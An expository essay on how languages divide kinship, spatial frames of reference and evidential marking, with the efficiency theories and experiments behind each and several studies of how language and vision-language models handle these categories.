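In 2012 Charles Kemp and Terry Regier proposed that real kinship systems strike a good balance between simplicity and informativeness. They measured a system's complexity as the smallest number of rules needed to define all its terms. The rules start from a few basic ideas, such as "parent" and "female", and each rule combines at most two ideas that are basic or already defined. For example, one rule defines a mother as a female parent, and a second defines a grandmother as the mother of a parent.

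English needs 15 rules for its kinship terms, while Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24 for its 18 terms. In Northern Paiute, a grandparent and grandchild use the same word for each other, and men and women have different words for their grandchildren.

A system also has a communicative cost, which is the information a listener still lacks after hearing a kinship term. When someone says "my grandmother", the listener lacks one bit if both grandmothers are equally likely. Kemp and Regier weighted each relative by how often people mention that relative in English and German texts. Parents come up more often than grandchildren, for example, so an ambiguous word for a parent adds more to the communicative cost.

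Kemp and Regier applied this to 487 languages with complete records. They considered 56 positions, on one family tree for a woman and one for a man, which allow about 10^55 possible systems. The real systems lay close to the best available trade-off between simplicity and informativeness, and few alternatives were better on both. They also rearranged each real system, for instance by swapping the patterns of words for grandparents and grandchildren. The originals usually scored better than the rearranged versions and rarely scored worse. That would explain why languages tend to make more distinctions among grandparents than among grandchildren, and more among siblings than among aunts and uncles.

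The 487 languages had 410 different systems between them, so efficiency allows many different systems, as it does with color. The main analysis also left out cousins, the relatives who matter most for telling the classical types apart. Levinson also objected that existing systems may cluster because they descend from one another, and that the theory limits which categories are good without explaining how they arise. Murdock, who compiled the data, had avoided including closely related languages with similar systems, which reduces the first problem but doesn't rule out descent in the distant past.

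### A measure with no rules in it

*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Phong Le, Mees Lindeman and Raquel Alhama, posted in 2025 and later revised) replaces rule length with a measure from information theory. It adapts the information bottleneck, the method behind the color results, in several ways. The color model assumes speakers are slightly unsure which shade they are seeing, but speakers know which relative they mean, so Le and colleagues removed that uncertainty. They also counted what is lost when a listener misinterprets a word, whereas the color model assumes an ideal listener.

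A speaker has a relative U in mind and says a word W. Complexity, C, is the information that the word carries about the relative, I(U;W). Loss, L, is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the listener gives to the right relative after hearing the word. Before the word, the listener's uncertainty is H(U) bits. The word can remove C bits of it, and a listener who interprets the word badly loses something more. So

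L ≥ H(U) − C

The two sides are equal when the listener's guesses match how the speaker actually uses the words.

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to mention any of four siblings: an elder brother, a younger brother, an elder sister or a younger sister. H(U) is then 2 bits. In English, the speaker chooses between two equally likely words, "brother" and "sister", so C is 1 bit. Either word leaves the listener with two equally likely siblings, so L is also 1 bit. Indonesian divides siblings by age, with *kakak* for an older sibling and *adik* for a younger one, and has the same C and L. But a language with one word for elder brothers and younger sisters and another for younger brothers and elder sisters would have the same values too.

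The last column below shows rule length in a simplified version of Kemp and Regier's scheme that takes "sibling", "older", "younger", "male" and "female" as given.

| Sibling vocabulary | C (bits) | L (bits) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| By sex, as in English | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By age, as in Indonesian | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Elder brother with younger sister, younger brother with elder sister | 1 | 1 | 8 |
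| Four words, as in Hindi | 2 | 0 | 6 |

In every row C and L add up to 2 bits, so every vocabulary is "optimal" and the information measure alone cannot explain which groupings occur. The measure depends on how many relatives share a word and how often people mention them, but not on whether those relatives have anything in common. The color model avoided this problem because similar colors are easy to confuse, which favored vocabularies that grouped neighboring colors.

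The odd pairing needs longer rules than the English system. "Brother" takes one rule, a male sibling, while each word in the odd pairing has to join two definitions with an "or", such as "elder brother or younger sister". Its rules are also longer than those of the Hindi system, yet its words tell the listener less about which sibling is meant. Rule length does not favor English over Indonesian, however, and it depends on which ideas are treated as basic. If "elder brother or younger sister" were a basic idea, the odd pairing would be the simple one. Kemp and Regier took their basic ideas from earlier work on kinship and assumed that everyone has them. Their theory therefore explains shared limits on vocabularies partly by assuming shared concepts, and this assumption also matters for whether an AI would find the same groupings natural.

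Learning experiments give this assumption some independent support. *Simple kinship systems are more learnable* (Smith, Frank and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with artificial languages in which people learned simpler kinship systems more easily, and their mistakes tended to make a system simpler but less informative.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that a vocabulary can be optimal in their sense and still be too ambiguous to be useful. They estimated from texts how often people mention each relative in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. With ideal listeners, all four languages fell exactly on the line, as follows from the equation. A language can depart from the line only if its listeners are not ideal. In the sibling example, if a listener who hears "brother" or "sister" always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the elder one, the loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.74 bits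 with the same vocabulary.

Le and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks to pick out members of a family tree by exchanging single invented words. When the networks were about as accurate as people, they came closer to the line than simulated human listeners with a 1 percent error rate. This shows that each listener network had learned to interpret its partner, but it gives no reason to think that the networks grouped relatives as any human language does.

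### Marriage, residence and the choice of system

Anthropologists have usually looked to social life to explain why societies have different kinship systems. Where people may marry cross cousins but not other cousins, separate words for the two are useful. Where small households live apart from their wider families, people have less reason to distinguish kinds of cousin, which would suit a system like the English one.

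Sam Passmore and Fiona Jordan tested 18 theories that link a social rule to a type of kinship terminology in 176 societies from three language families (Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan). Earlier support for these theories had come mostly from simple counts, which do not account for common descent. Passmore and Jordan instead used family trees of the languages to test whether the rule and the terminology had tended to change together. Of 57 tests, 19 were positive. Two theories had support in two of the families, and none had support in all three.

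Support for the theory about cousin marriage, for example, varied between language families. Iroquois-type terms and a preference for marrying cross cousins tended to change together in Austronesian and Bantu, but none of the sampled Uto-Aztecan societies with Iroquois-type terms practiced cross-cousin marriage.

Passmore and Jordan attribute these results partly to the six-type classification. Lozi, in Zambia, and Tongan, in Polynesia, both count as Hawaiian, but Lozi speakers distinguish cousins by sex, while Tongan speakers distinguish them by whether they are the same sex as the speaker. Grouping such systems together could hide a real link with social rules. The tests are therefore good evidence against simple universal laws connecting these types to social rules, but weaker evidence that social life has little influence on kinship terms.

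*Kinbank* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2023) has since provided better data, with 210,903 kinship terms from 1,229 languages. The database matches each term to positions on the family tree, so Dutch *neef* appears under both male cousin and nephew. This avoids treating English categories as the standard, though it leaves out other things a term may imply, such as duties or respect. When Passmore and colleagues used the database to re-examine Bantu languages, they found no evidence that cross-cousin marriage had evolved together with the Iroquois pattern of words for parents, aunts and uncles. The earlier positive result had relied on types defined mainly by words for cousins. Even within one language family, the result seems to depend on which kinship terms researchers examine.

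Kinbank gives firmer evidence that languages tend to use the same features. In *Efficient communication drives the semantic structure of kinship terminology*, Hallam, Kirby and colleagues (2025) compared how similar relatives are with how similar the words for them are, as "grandmother" and "grandfather" are in English. For each language, they weighted six features so that similarity in meaning best matched similarity in spelling. Generation had some weight in every language. Next came the relative's sex, whether the relative is in the speaker's direct line, and the sex of the person who links them. Relative age and the speaker's own sex usually came last.

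This universal applies to whole systems of kinship terms rather than to individual words, so generation can matter in a language even if some of its terms cover more than one generation, as the shared word for grandparent and grandchild does in Northern Paiute. Maisy Hallam and colleagues allowed for differences between language families, so inheritance within those families is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

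Hallam, Kirby and colleagues (2026) later tested whether individuals have the same preferences, in *Individual preferences during classification align with kin term semantics across languages*. Participants learned an invented word, such as *kawuka*, for one relative and chose which of two others should share it. One might share the first relative's generation but not their sex, and the other their sex but not their generation. Participants mostly chose the relative who shared the feature that ranks higher across languages, although they struggled when the features concerned relationships between people rather than the individuals themselves. Adult participants already speak a language with kinship terms, which may account for some of their preferences.

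### Kinship terms in language models

Kinship terms test whether a language model can use categories that English lacks. Pardasani and Singh asked five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts covered 25 relationships. In the main condition, they stated each relationship exactly, as in "father's elder brother". The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term in 72.29 percent of its messages, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, in 24.24 percent.

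Two of the models also took a multiple-choice test on the same relationships. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, picked the right term from four options in 90.67 percent of 75 cases, but produced it in 36.00 percent of its attempts at the same cases. Llama-3.3-70B scored 77.92 percent on the multiple-choice test and 24.24 percent on the messages.

Sahil Pardasani and Madhusudan Singh call the difference between the multiple-choice and writing scores an "evaluation-format gap" and caution against concluding that the models have learned the words but fail to use them. The multiple-choice test displays the right answer, requires no spelling or native script, and mostly offers wrong options that are easy to eliminate. A model can fail the writing test for reasons unrelated to kinship. Llama-3.3-70B never used the Korean script in 162 Korean messages, so it scored zero there regardless of what it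 had learned about Korean kinship. The scoring program also counted only words on a fixed list, which could exclude valid regional forms.

Some of the errors do look like errors about categories. GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother when the English prompt specified a mother's mother. Across all five models, Hindi terms for relatives on the father's side were correct 43.3 percentage points more often than the matching terms for the mother's side. In Tamil the difference was 9.2 points, even though four of the five pairs compared have the same word on both sides, so noise can produce a difference of about that size. The Hindi difference is much larger, but it varied widely across models. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 90 points, while GLM-5.1 had a gap of only 3.3.

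Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, tested how four models reason about family trees. Each of 500 pairs of problems had the same structure, but one version used familiar kinship words and the other used invented words with explicit definitions. A model that reasoned only from the relationships should have done equally well on both. All four did better with the familiar words, by 35.6 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B but only 5.4 for Qwen3.8-Max. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed could reduce the gap substantially. Pashby therefore describes the gap as a dependence on how the problem is presented rather than a fixed inability to handle the relationships.

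## Ways of describing where things are

Words such as "left" and "north" describe where one thing is relative to another. To use them, a speaker needs a coordinate system for direction, which linguists call a frame of reference. Languages differ in the frames their speakers rely on, and since the 1990s researchers have argued about whether speakers also remember scenes differently.

Suppose a woman faces north and looks at a parked truck. The truck points east, so its front is on her right, and a ball lies just beyond the front bumper. She can say where the ball is in the relative frame, which depends on a viewpoint, in the intrinsic frame, which depends on the truck's parts, or in the absolute frame, which depends on fixed directions.

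| Frame | Her description | What a listener needs to know | If she walks to the far side and looks back | If the truck turns around on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | The ball is to the right of the truck | Where she is looking from | "Right" becomes "left" | No change |
| Intrinsic | The ball is in front of the truck | Which end is the front, and which way it points | No change | "In front" becomes "behind" |
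| Absolute | The ball is east of the truck | Which way is east | No change | No change |

The frames also support different inferences. If the ball is east of the truck and the truck is east of a tree, then the ball is east of the tree, wherever anyone stands. The same reasoning works for "to the right of" only if both statements are made from the same viewpoint. The reasoning fails in the intrinsic frame, because a ball can be at the front of a truck, and the truck at the front of a house, while the ball is past the corner of the house.

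Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2011), in *Plasticity of human spatial cognition*, report that speakers of most European languages mainly use the relative frame and keep compass directions for large distances, such as between towns. Mopan, a Mayan language, relies mainly on the intrinsic frame. Many other languages use the absolute frame at every scale, even for things on a table. Its fixed directions can come from the landscape instead of the compass. *Spatialization of Time in Mian* mentions rivers and coastlines, and speakers of Tzeltal in Tenejapa, a community in southeastern Mexico, use the overall slope of their land. According to *Time and Space in Tzeltal*, they describe both near and distant things as uphill or downhill of each other and have no conventional way to say that a tree is to the left of a house. They do sometimes use "front" and "back" from the speaker's viewpoint.

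### Three versions of the relative frame

A tree has no front, so a speaker who says a ball is "in front of" a tree has to treat one side as the front. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three conventions. English speakers treat the near side of the tree as its front and keep their own left and right (the reflected convention). Speakers of Hausa, a West African language, also keep their own left and right, but they usually treat the far side as the front, as if the tree faced the same way they do (translated). Tamil speakers treat the tree like a person facing them, so the near side is the front and left and right are reversed (rotated).

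| Version | A ball between the speaker and the tree | A ball beside the tree, on the speaker's right |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected (English) | In front of the tree | Right of the tree |
| Translated (Hausa) | Behind the tree | Right of the tree |
| Rotated (Tamil) | In front of the tree | Left of the tree |

An English speaker and a Hausa speaker who hear that a ball is "in front of the tree" may look for it on opposite sides, even if both interpret the phrase from the speaker's viewpoint. Hausa allows the English reading too, but its speakers favor it less and may find it confusing. The usual Hausa reading also occurs outside Africa, as *Turn around to have a look?* reports for Tongan.

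### The rotation experiment

How people talk about a scene doesn't show how they remember it. In 1993 Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson reported a test that can separate the two, and many researchers have used versions of it since.

A participant faces north at a table and memorizes a row of toy animals that are walking to the right, which is also east. The experimenter removes the toys, takes the participant to a second table where they face south, and asks them to rebuild the row. Someone who remembered the animals as walking right will make them walk right again, which is now west, while someone who remembered them as walking east will make them walk east, which is now left.

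Psychologists call a strategy egocentric if it depends on the participant's own body, and allocentric if it depends on anything else. An allocentric strategy can be geocentric, using the larger surroundings, or object-centered, using something nearby such as a door.

Eric Pederson, Levinson, Asifa Majid and others collected similar results from many communities. Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2006) summarize the pattern in *Cognitive Cladistics and Cultural Override in Hominid Spatial Cognition*. Speakers of languages that rely on absolute directions, as Tzeltal does, tended to rebuild the row geocentrically, while speakers of Dutch and English tended to rebuild it egocentrically.

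One explanation is that people store scenes in a form they can later talk about. A Tzeltal speaker who remembers that a cup stood on the right cannot later say whether it stood uphill or downhill without also remembering which way they were facing. Years of having to say where things are in these terms could make the geocentric strategy automatic. If this explanation is right, the result would be a clear case of linguistic relativity. The effect would also be larger than the tenth-of-a-second difference in the Russian color experiment, because the two groups build visibly different rows.

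### Landmarks and the meaning of "the same"

Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that the communities differed in more than language. Some participants could see a landscape or other landmarks during the test and others could not. Li and Gleitman reported that English-speaking American students gave more allocentric answers when landmarks were available. They suggested that a community's surroundings may shape how its members both reason and talk about space.

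Levinson and colleagues replied in the same year that these students had probably used an object-centered strategy, which a 180-degree turn cannot distinguish from a geocentric one. If a toy pond stands at the east end of both tables, a student who remembers the animals as walking toward the pond will build the same row as a Tzeltal speaker who remembers them as walking east. The three strategies each produce a different row if participants instead turn 90 degrees and move around a landmark.

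Another objection was that the instructions are ambiguous. The participant has to rebuild "the same" row, and the egocentric and geocentric answers are each the same in some respect. People may choose the sense of "same" that is usual in their community, without finding the other sense any harder. Li, Linda Abarbanell, Gleitman and Anna Papafragou therefore gave Tzeltal speakers problems with only one correct answer. In results from 2011, the speakers easily solved problems that required an egocentric strategy, and generally did better on those than on problems that required a geocentric one.

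That is strong evidence against the idea that people without words for left and right regions of space cannot think in those terms. The original finding still holds, because Tzeltal speakers still tend to choose the geocentric row when they are free to choose either.

### Habit and ability

In 2006, Haun and colleagues tested how easily people learn each strategy. They worked with Dutch speakers and with the Haiǁom, hunter-gatherers in northern Namibia who almost always use absolute directions, although their language has words for left and right. Each group had 12 adults and 12 children, after the researchers excluded 15 other people because of how they performed.

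Two tables each held five identical cups, arranged like the five on a die. A participant watched an experimenter hide a block under a cup on one table, then turned 180 degrees to the other table and guessed which cup there hid a second block. After each guess the experimenter showed the right answer. The second block was in the egocentrically matching position for ten trials, the object-centered one for ten and the geocentric one for ten, in varying order, and nobody announced when the rule changed. The results table gives the percentage of correct guesses; chance is 20 percent.

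| Rule | Dutch | Haiǁom |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 82.0 | 20.6 |
| Object-centered | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Geocentric | 60.7 | 54.4 |

Each group did better with the frame its speakers mostly use than with the one they rarely use. But the Dutch participants also scored slightly higher than the Haiǁom on the geocentric rule. Haun and colleagues thought more schooling was the most likely reason for the overall Dutch advantage.

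The Haiǁom score of 20.6 percent shows that the egocentric rule did not occur to participants quickly. The test can't establish whether they were unable to use left and right. No one told them the rule, and they had only eight informative trials in which to discover it, because in two of every ten trials the block was under the middle cup, which fits all three rules. Haun and colleagues concluded that cultures differ in preference and proficiency, and that people everywhere are capable of all three strategies.

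In their 2011 study, Dutch and Haiǁom schoolchildren rebuilt a simple row of toys after a 90-degree turn, and again their strategies matched their languages. The researchers then used a more complex layout, with several toys facing different ways. They reasoned that if all children had the same natural strategy and only overrode it to follow local custom, a harder task should make them fall back on it. The difference between the groups persisted.

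The complex layout also makes silent talking an unlikely explanation. A child can remember a row of animals as one short sentence, but would need a long string of sentences for the complex layout. In the Russian color experiment, by contrast, the effect disappeared when people rehearsed digits, which kept them from using words.

Finally, the researchers told the children to use the strategy they did not normally use. The children could not switch easily, and they made more mistakes when they tried. Haun and colleagues concluded that the groups differ in "competence" as well as preference.

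The word makes the conflict with the Tzeltal results sound sharper than it is. The Haiǁom children's trouble shows that a frame people rarely use is harder to apply in a demanding task, but the Tzeltal speakers' success shows that people can still use such a frame when a problem requires it. Neither result suggests that any group lacks the concept, though the difference in practice is large enough to change what people do and remember.

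### Children and apes

Immanuel Kant held that people's basic sense of space comes from their own bodies, and many cognitive scientists have agreed. If so, the egocentric strategy is natural and the geocentric one is learned. To test this, Haun and colleagues gave a simpler version of the cup task to 12 German four-year-olds and 13 great apes (orangutans, gorillas, bonobos and chimpanzees). Each table had three cups in a line, so only two rules were possible, one egocentric and one allocentric.

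Participants guessed correctly 49.5 percent of the time under the allocentric rule and 27.5 percent of the time under the egocentric rule (chance was 33 percent). The species did not differ reliably. In another experiment, apes learned to pick a cup at one end of a row and then turned around. After turning, they chose the allocentric match for the trained cup about 21 percentage points more often than before training, and the egocentric match about 16 points less often.

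Haun and colleagues infer that humans inherited an allocentric bias from an ancestor they share with the other great apes, and that some cultures, including European ones, train people out of it. The German children are the most interesting evidence because they were growing up with a language that mainly uses the relative frame. But the samples were small, with only two gorillas in the cup task, and the researchers excluded 11 participants from that task. Because the three cups were in a line, the task also could not separate geocentric from object-centered strategies, so it is better evidence against an inborn egocentric default than for any particular alternative.

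### Different frames on different axes

Nearly all of these experiments used rows that ran from left to right. In *Different reference frames on different axes*, Pitt, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) also used rows that ran from front to back, and found that the same people used different frames of reference for the two directions.

The participants were Tsimane' adults, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. In one task, the experimenter indicated one of five cups in a row. The participant touched it, turned 180 degrees, and touched the "same" cup in another row. When the rows ran from left to right, 71.3 percent of the answers that fitted a frame were allocentric. When they ran from front to back, 75.9 percent were egocentric. In another task, participants rebuilt rows of three objects. Front-to-back rows were again mostly egocentric (86 percent), and left-to-right rows were more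 often allocentric (62 percent), though that preference could have been due to chance. In each task, about two thirds of individuals showed this difference between left-to-right and front-to-back rows.

A lack of vocabulary cannot be the reason, because 92 percent of the participants whose vocabulary the researchers checked correctly named their left and right hands, and some used the same words for regions of space without prompting. Pitt and colleagues propose that people use whichever direction is easiest to perceive or remember. Left and right are hard to tell apart, which is why children confuse "b" with "d" more than "d" with "q". Reading, driving and using taps give people practice at telling them apart. In line with this, Tsimane' adults with more schooling showed a smaller difference between the axes.

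A simpler explanation for the result is that participants may have remembered cups in a front-to-back row by their distance, for example as "the near one". Pitt and colleagues doubt this, partly because people did not mention distance more often when they described front-to-back arrangements.

Those descriptions came from another 36 Tsimane' adults, who worked in pairs. One described how a toy pig and chicken were placed so that the other, behind a screen, could copy the arrangement. Overall, people used more allocentric language for left-right relations than for front-back ones, much as in the memory tasks. But this difference came from statements about which way the animals faced. There was no reliable difference in statements about where they stood, even though only position mattered in the cup task. Language therefore matched memory less closely than the overall result suggests.

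Even if language and memory matched perfectly, this would not show that language shapes memory. Memory could shape language, or the surroundings could shape both. Pitt and colleagues add that language cannot explain why speakers of the same language differ, or why languages came to differ. Their results also undermine the idea that each community has one dominant frame of reference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Combine Reference Frames to Orient Themselves* describes later work by Benjamin Pitt in which people in different cultures combined the two kinds of frame.

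### Spatial frames in AI models

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, needs a frame of reference to interpret phrases like "left" or "in front of" in a question. In 2024 Lee and colleagues published COMFORT, a test of which frames such models use. Its computer-generated images show a ball at various positions around another object, which may have a front, like a car, or lack one, like a second ball. The model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the car.

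Six of the nine models followed English usage, taking the camera's viewpoint and treating the near side of an object as its front. The other three had no clear preference. When prompts asked for the viewpoint of the car or of a person in the scene, all nine models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Lee and colleagues also tested one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 109 languages. It tended to use the relative frame in nearly all of them, and it used the reflected version found in English even in Tamil and Hausa. The researchers measured the distance between its answers and each convention. In Tamil, the distance was 40.4 for the reflected version and 55.2 for the rotated version that Tamil speakers prefer. In Hausa, it was 41.0 for the reflected version and 53.0 for the translated one.

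GPT-4 could follow either the Russian or the English system of color words, depending on the language of the question. Spatial conventions may be harder to learn from text and captions, because a sentence about a ball in front of a tree seldom shows which side the writer meant. Lee and colleagues also point out that developers often train multilingual models on captions machine-translated from English.

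The 109-language result has two weaknesses. The researchers produced the prompts with Google's translation software and checked them by translating them back. This check cannot detect a difference in convention, because a Hausa phrase will come back as "in front of" whichever side its speakers mean. COMFORT also left out the absolute frame, so it doesn't show how a model would handle a language like Tzeltal.

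GPT-4o is now an old model, and there appears to be no newer test of whether models follow each language's own convention, so it is unknown whether current models still apply English conventions to Hausa. In the closest recent work, *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) tested models in four languages and found that the models used words like "this" and "that" differently from people, especially when the choice depended on distance.

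*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in eight languages on written descriptions of rooms, with versions in all three frames. Its main results measure the models' accuracy, not which frame a model adopts when the wording leaves it open. Every model with a reasonable grasp of the basic facts did far worse when it had to work out directions from another viewpoint. In English, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from about 89 percent to about 25 percent. But native speakers who took a sample of the same test without making notes got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language, so the low scores may reflect the test's format more than the models' abilities. The paper also classes Japanese as a language whose speakers prefer the intrinsic frame, which fits poorly with Pitt and colleagues' report that Japanese speakers preferred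 egocentric strategies for left-right arrangements.

Newer models still have trouble changing frames on request. In *FrameEvidence*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in Chinese about the same images in three frames: one based on the camera, one on a named object and one on an axis of the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, answering all three questions correctly for 5 of 48 scenes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so for at most 3. A model that got each question right half the time, independently of the others, would succeed on about 6. One person answered 98.4 percent of a sample of the benchmark's questions correctly.

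These scores probably understate what the models can do. Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 at a low reasoning setting and limited Claude to 32 tokens of output, which left it almost no room to work through a change of viewpoint.

The image itself may contribute to models' errors about other viewpoints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, compared a small model's answers with and without the picture. Without it, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points on questions about the camera's view but rose by 1.1 points on questions about another viewpoint. Wang and colleagues argue that captions rarely specify a frame of reference, so models learn to link "left" with the left side of the picture, which interferes when a question is about someone else's left. To avoid this, they used other software to estimate the objects' three-dimensional positions and convert them to the requested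 viewpoint. The model received only a written description of the result, and its accuracy on such questions rose by about 10 percent.

A robot that interprets directions in the wrong frame of reference may go to the wrong place. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a request to find the plant to the right of a sofa that faces the observer. The observer's right is the sofa's left, so a robot that always uses the camera's view may go to the wrong plant. They trained models to describe the scene from both viewpoints, even when the question does not specify one.

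## Grammar that marks how a speaker knows

In some languages, speakers have to use grammatical markers, called evidentials, to show how they learned what they are reporting. The Turkish past-tense suffixes -DI and -mIş are examples (the capitals stand for sounds that change to suit the word). *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) gives the sentences *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, which both mean that Ahmet saw Ali. A speaker typically says *gördü* after witnessing the event, and *görmüş* after hearing about it or working it out from clues.

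English speakers can indicate their source with "apparently" or "I heard that", but they don't have to. Some languages require much more detail about the source than Turkish does. *Evidentiality in language and cognition* (Papafragou, Li and colleagues, 2007) gives five ways to say "he played soccer" in Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil.

| Tuyuca verb | What it conveys about the evidence |
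|---|---|
| *apé-wi* | I saw him play |
| *apé-ti* | I heard him and the game but did not see them |
| *apé-yi* | I have seen signs that he played but did not see him play |
| *apé-yigi* | Someone told me |
| *apé-hĩyi* | It is reasonable to assume that he did |

### Which sources languages mark

The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald distinguished six sources that evidentials can mark: sight, the other senses, inference from visible evidence (such as smoke from a fire), assumption, hearsay and quotation. Most systems merge some of these. An earlier survey of 32 languages by Thomas Willett found three main types: perception, reasoning and reports from others. Papafragou and colleagues note that no known evidential marks divine revelation, legal edict, parental advice or gut feeling, although people can find all of these important. Many languages have no evidentials, so the shared element is a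 limit on which systems are possible.

*Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, de Haan's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, covers 418 languages. Of these, 181 (43 percent) had no grammatical evidentials, 166 (40 percent) had them only for indirect evidence, and 71 (17 percent) had them for both direct and indirect evidence. None marked direct evidence alone, possibly because listeners assume a speaker has good evidence unless something indicates otherwise, so a marker is more useful for hearsay than for what the speaker saw.

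Aikhenvald estimates that only about a quarter of languages have evidentials. De Haan's total is higher at least partly because it includes auxiliary verbs and particles. It includes Dutch, for example, because *het moet een goede film zijn* (literally "it must be a good film") can mean that the speaker has heard good things about the film. It excludes English because "must" also expresses how confident the speaker is. According to *Evidentiality and the ecology of language*, grammatical evidentials develop out of other ways of expressing an information source, so any count depends on which forms a linguist accepts as grammatical.

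Evidentials are almost absent from Africa and widespread in the Americas, with some of the largest systems in California and the western Amazon. De Haan concludes that languages borrow them from neighbors more than they inherit them from ancestor languages. The 237 languages with evidentials therefore amount to far fewer than 237 independent cases.

In *The forms and meanings of grammatical markers support efficient communication*, Mollica, Bacon and colleagues (2021) tested whether evidential systems are efficient in the same sense as color vocabularies, using the same information bottleneck measure. Aikhenvald's six sources can be sorted into groups in 203 ways, but the 184 languages in the study, from 61 families, used only 16 systems. Most of these were close to the best available trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. The statistical support was weaker for evidentials than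 for grammatical number and tense.

| Language | How it groups the six sources | Complexity (bits) | Information lost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sissala | Hearsay and quotation; everything else | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Abkhaz | Sight and other senses; everything else | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Quechua | Sight and other senses; inference and assumption; hearsay and quotation | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | Sight; everything else | 1.00 | 0.26 |
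| Barasano | Sight; other senses; inference and assumption; hearsay and quotation | 1.35 | 0.01 |

Turkish does badly here. It has fewer markers than Quechua, yet its system is more complex and loses more information. The reason is partly an assumption about how often people cite each source. If a language has two markers and speakers use the first with probability p, the complexity is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

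which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two are equally common. Francis Mollica and colleagues estimated the frequencies from one collection of Quechua texts. Quechua uses the same marker for sight and the other senses, so they split its frequency evenly between the two. The value for Abkhaz implies that sight and the other senses together make up about 93 percent of cases, so sight alone makes up about 47 percent. That puts the Turkish boundary almost exactly in the middle. If sight made up nine tenths of direct evidence instead of half, p would be about 0.84 and the complexity of the Turkish system would fall to about 0.63 bits.

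Mollica and colleagues call their conclusions about evidentials tentative. Their model also takes the six sources as given and assumes that people everywhere confuse them in the same way. Like the kinship model with its basic ideas, it can explain why languages group the sources as they do but can't show whether everyone has the concepts.

### Source and certainty

The kind of evidence a speaker has is different from how sure the speaker is. A patient may be certain of what a doctor told them but doubt something they saw in poor light. In *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, de Haan argues that speakers use an evidential to assert what their evidence is, and a word like "might" to evaluate how committed they are to the statement. He presents this against the common view that evidentials express certainty.

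How a speaker knows something and how sure they are of it are hard to separate in practice, because people are usually surer of what they saw than of what they were told. Papafragou and colleagues cite three Quechua forms of the sentence "it will die". They translate the suffix *-mi* as "I assert", *-shi* as "I was told" and *-chi* as "perhaps". Mollica and colleagues class the same three suffixes as markers of perception, report and reasoning. But nobody can have seen a future death, so *-mi* must express something like commitment in this sentence.

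Similarly, Turkish speakers can use -mIş for an event they saw clearly if it was so surprising that they could hardly believe it. Some linguists also doubt that -DI marks direct evidence. They treat it as an ordinary past tense and suggest that listeners infer from context that the speaker was there.

Sercan Karakaş and Yusuf Şimşek tested whether trust affects the choice of suffix when the type of source stays the same. They asked 75 native speakers living in Turkey to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...". Other sentences cited a less reliable source, such as the lady next door. In both cases the speaker got the information from someone else, so a strict rule about sources would favor -mIş throughout.

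Participants used -DI in 36.5 percent of their answers when the source was unreliable and in 48.5 percent when it was reliable. Their use of -mIş fell from 33.9 to 23.1 percent. The remaining answers, 28 to 30 percent in each condition, used neither suffix. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the choice of suffix depends on the quality of a source as well as its type.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that -DI simply means "I witnessed this", because -DI was the more common suffix even for the neighbor's news. But the result leaves open whether -DI is an evidential that speakers extend to trusted reports or a past tense that they avoid when in doubt. The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, for two reasons. First, official announcements differ from neighbors' remarks in style as well as reliability, and people may associate -DI with official language. Second, the significance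 tests treat the 3,000 answers as independent, although each person gave 40 of them.

### Do speakers of evidential languages track sources better?

Benjamin Lee Whorf, the American linguist most closely associated with linguistic relativity, expected grammar to affect how people think. English speakers use the same construction in "I see that it is red" and "I see that it is new", although they see the color and infer the newness. Whorf wrote that Hopi speakers use different forms for the two, and that this habit lets them distinguish seeing from inferring without effort.

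Anna Papafragou and colleagues tested the idea with Korean children aged three and four. Korean verbs can end in *-e*, which suggests direct evidence, or *-tay*, which marks hearsay. In one task, an experimenter either let a child look into a hiding place in a dollhouse or told the child what was there, and then asked how the child knew. In another, one puppet looked into a cabinet while a second puppet kicked it, and the child had to say which puppet knew what was inside. The Korean children answered 81 percent of the questions correctly and English-speaking children of the same age answered 77 percent, which was not a reliable difference.

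The Korean children scored 87 percent on questions about their own knowledge, which is what evidentials usually mark, and the English speakers scored 78 percent. Papafragou and colleagues doubt that grammar explains the difference. In one experiment, the youngest Korean children answered about 71 percent of the source questions correctly but used *-tay* in only 44 percent of their reports of what a puppet had said.

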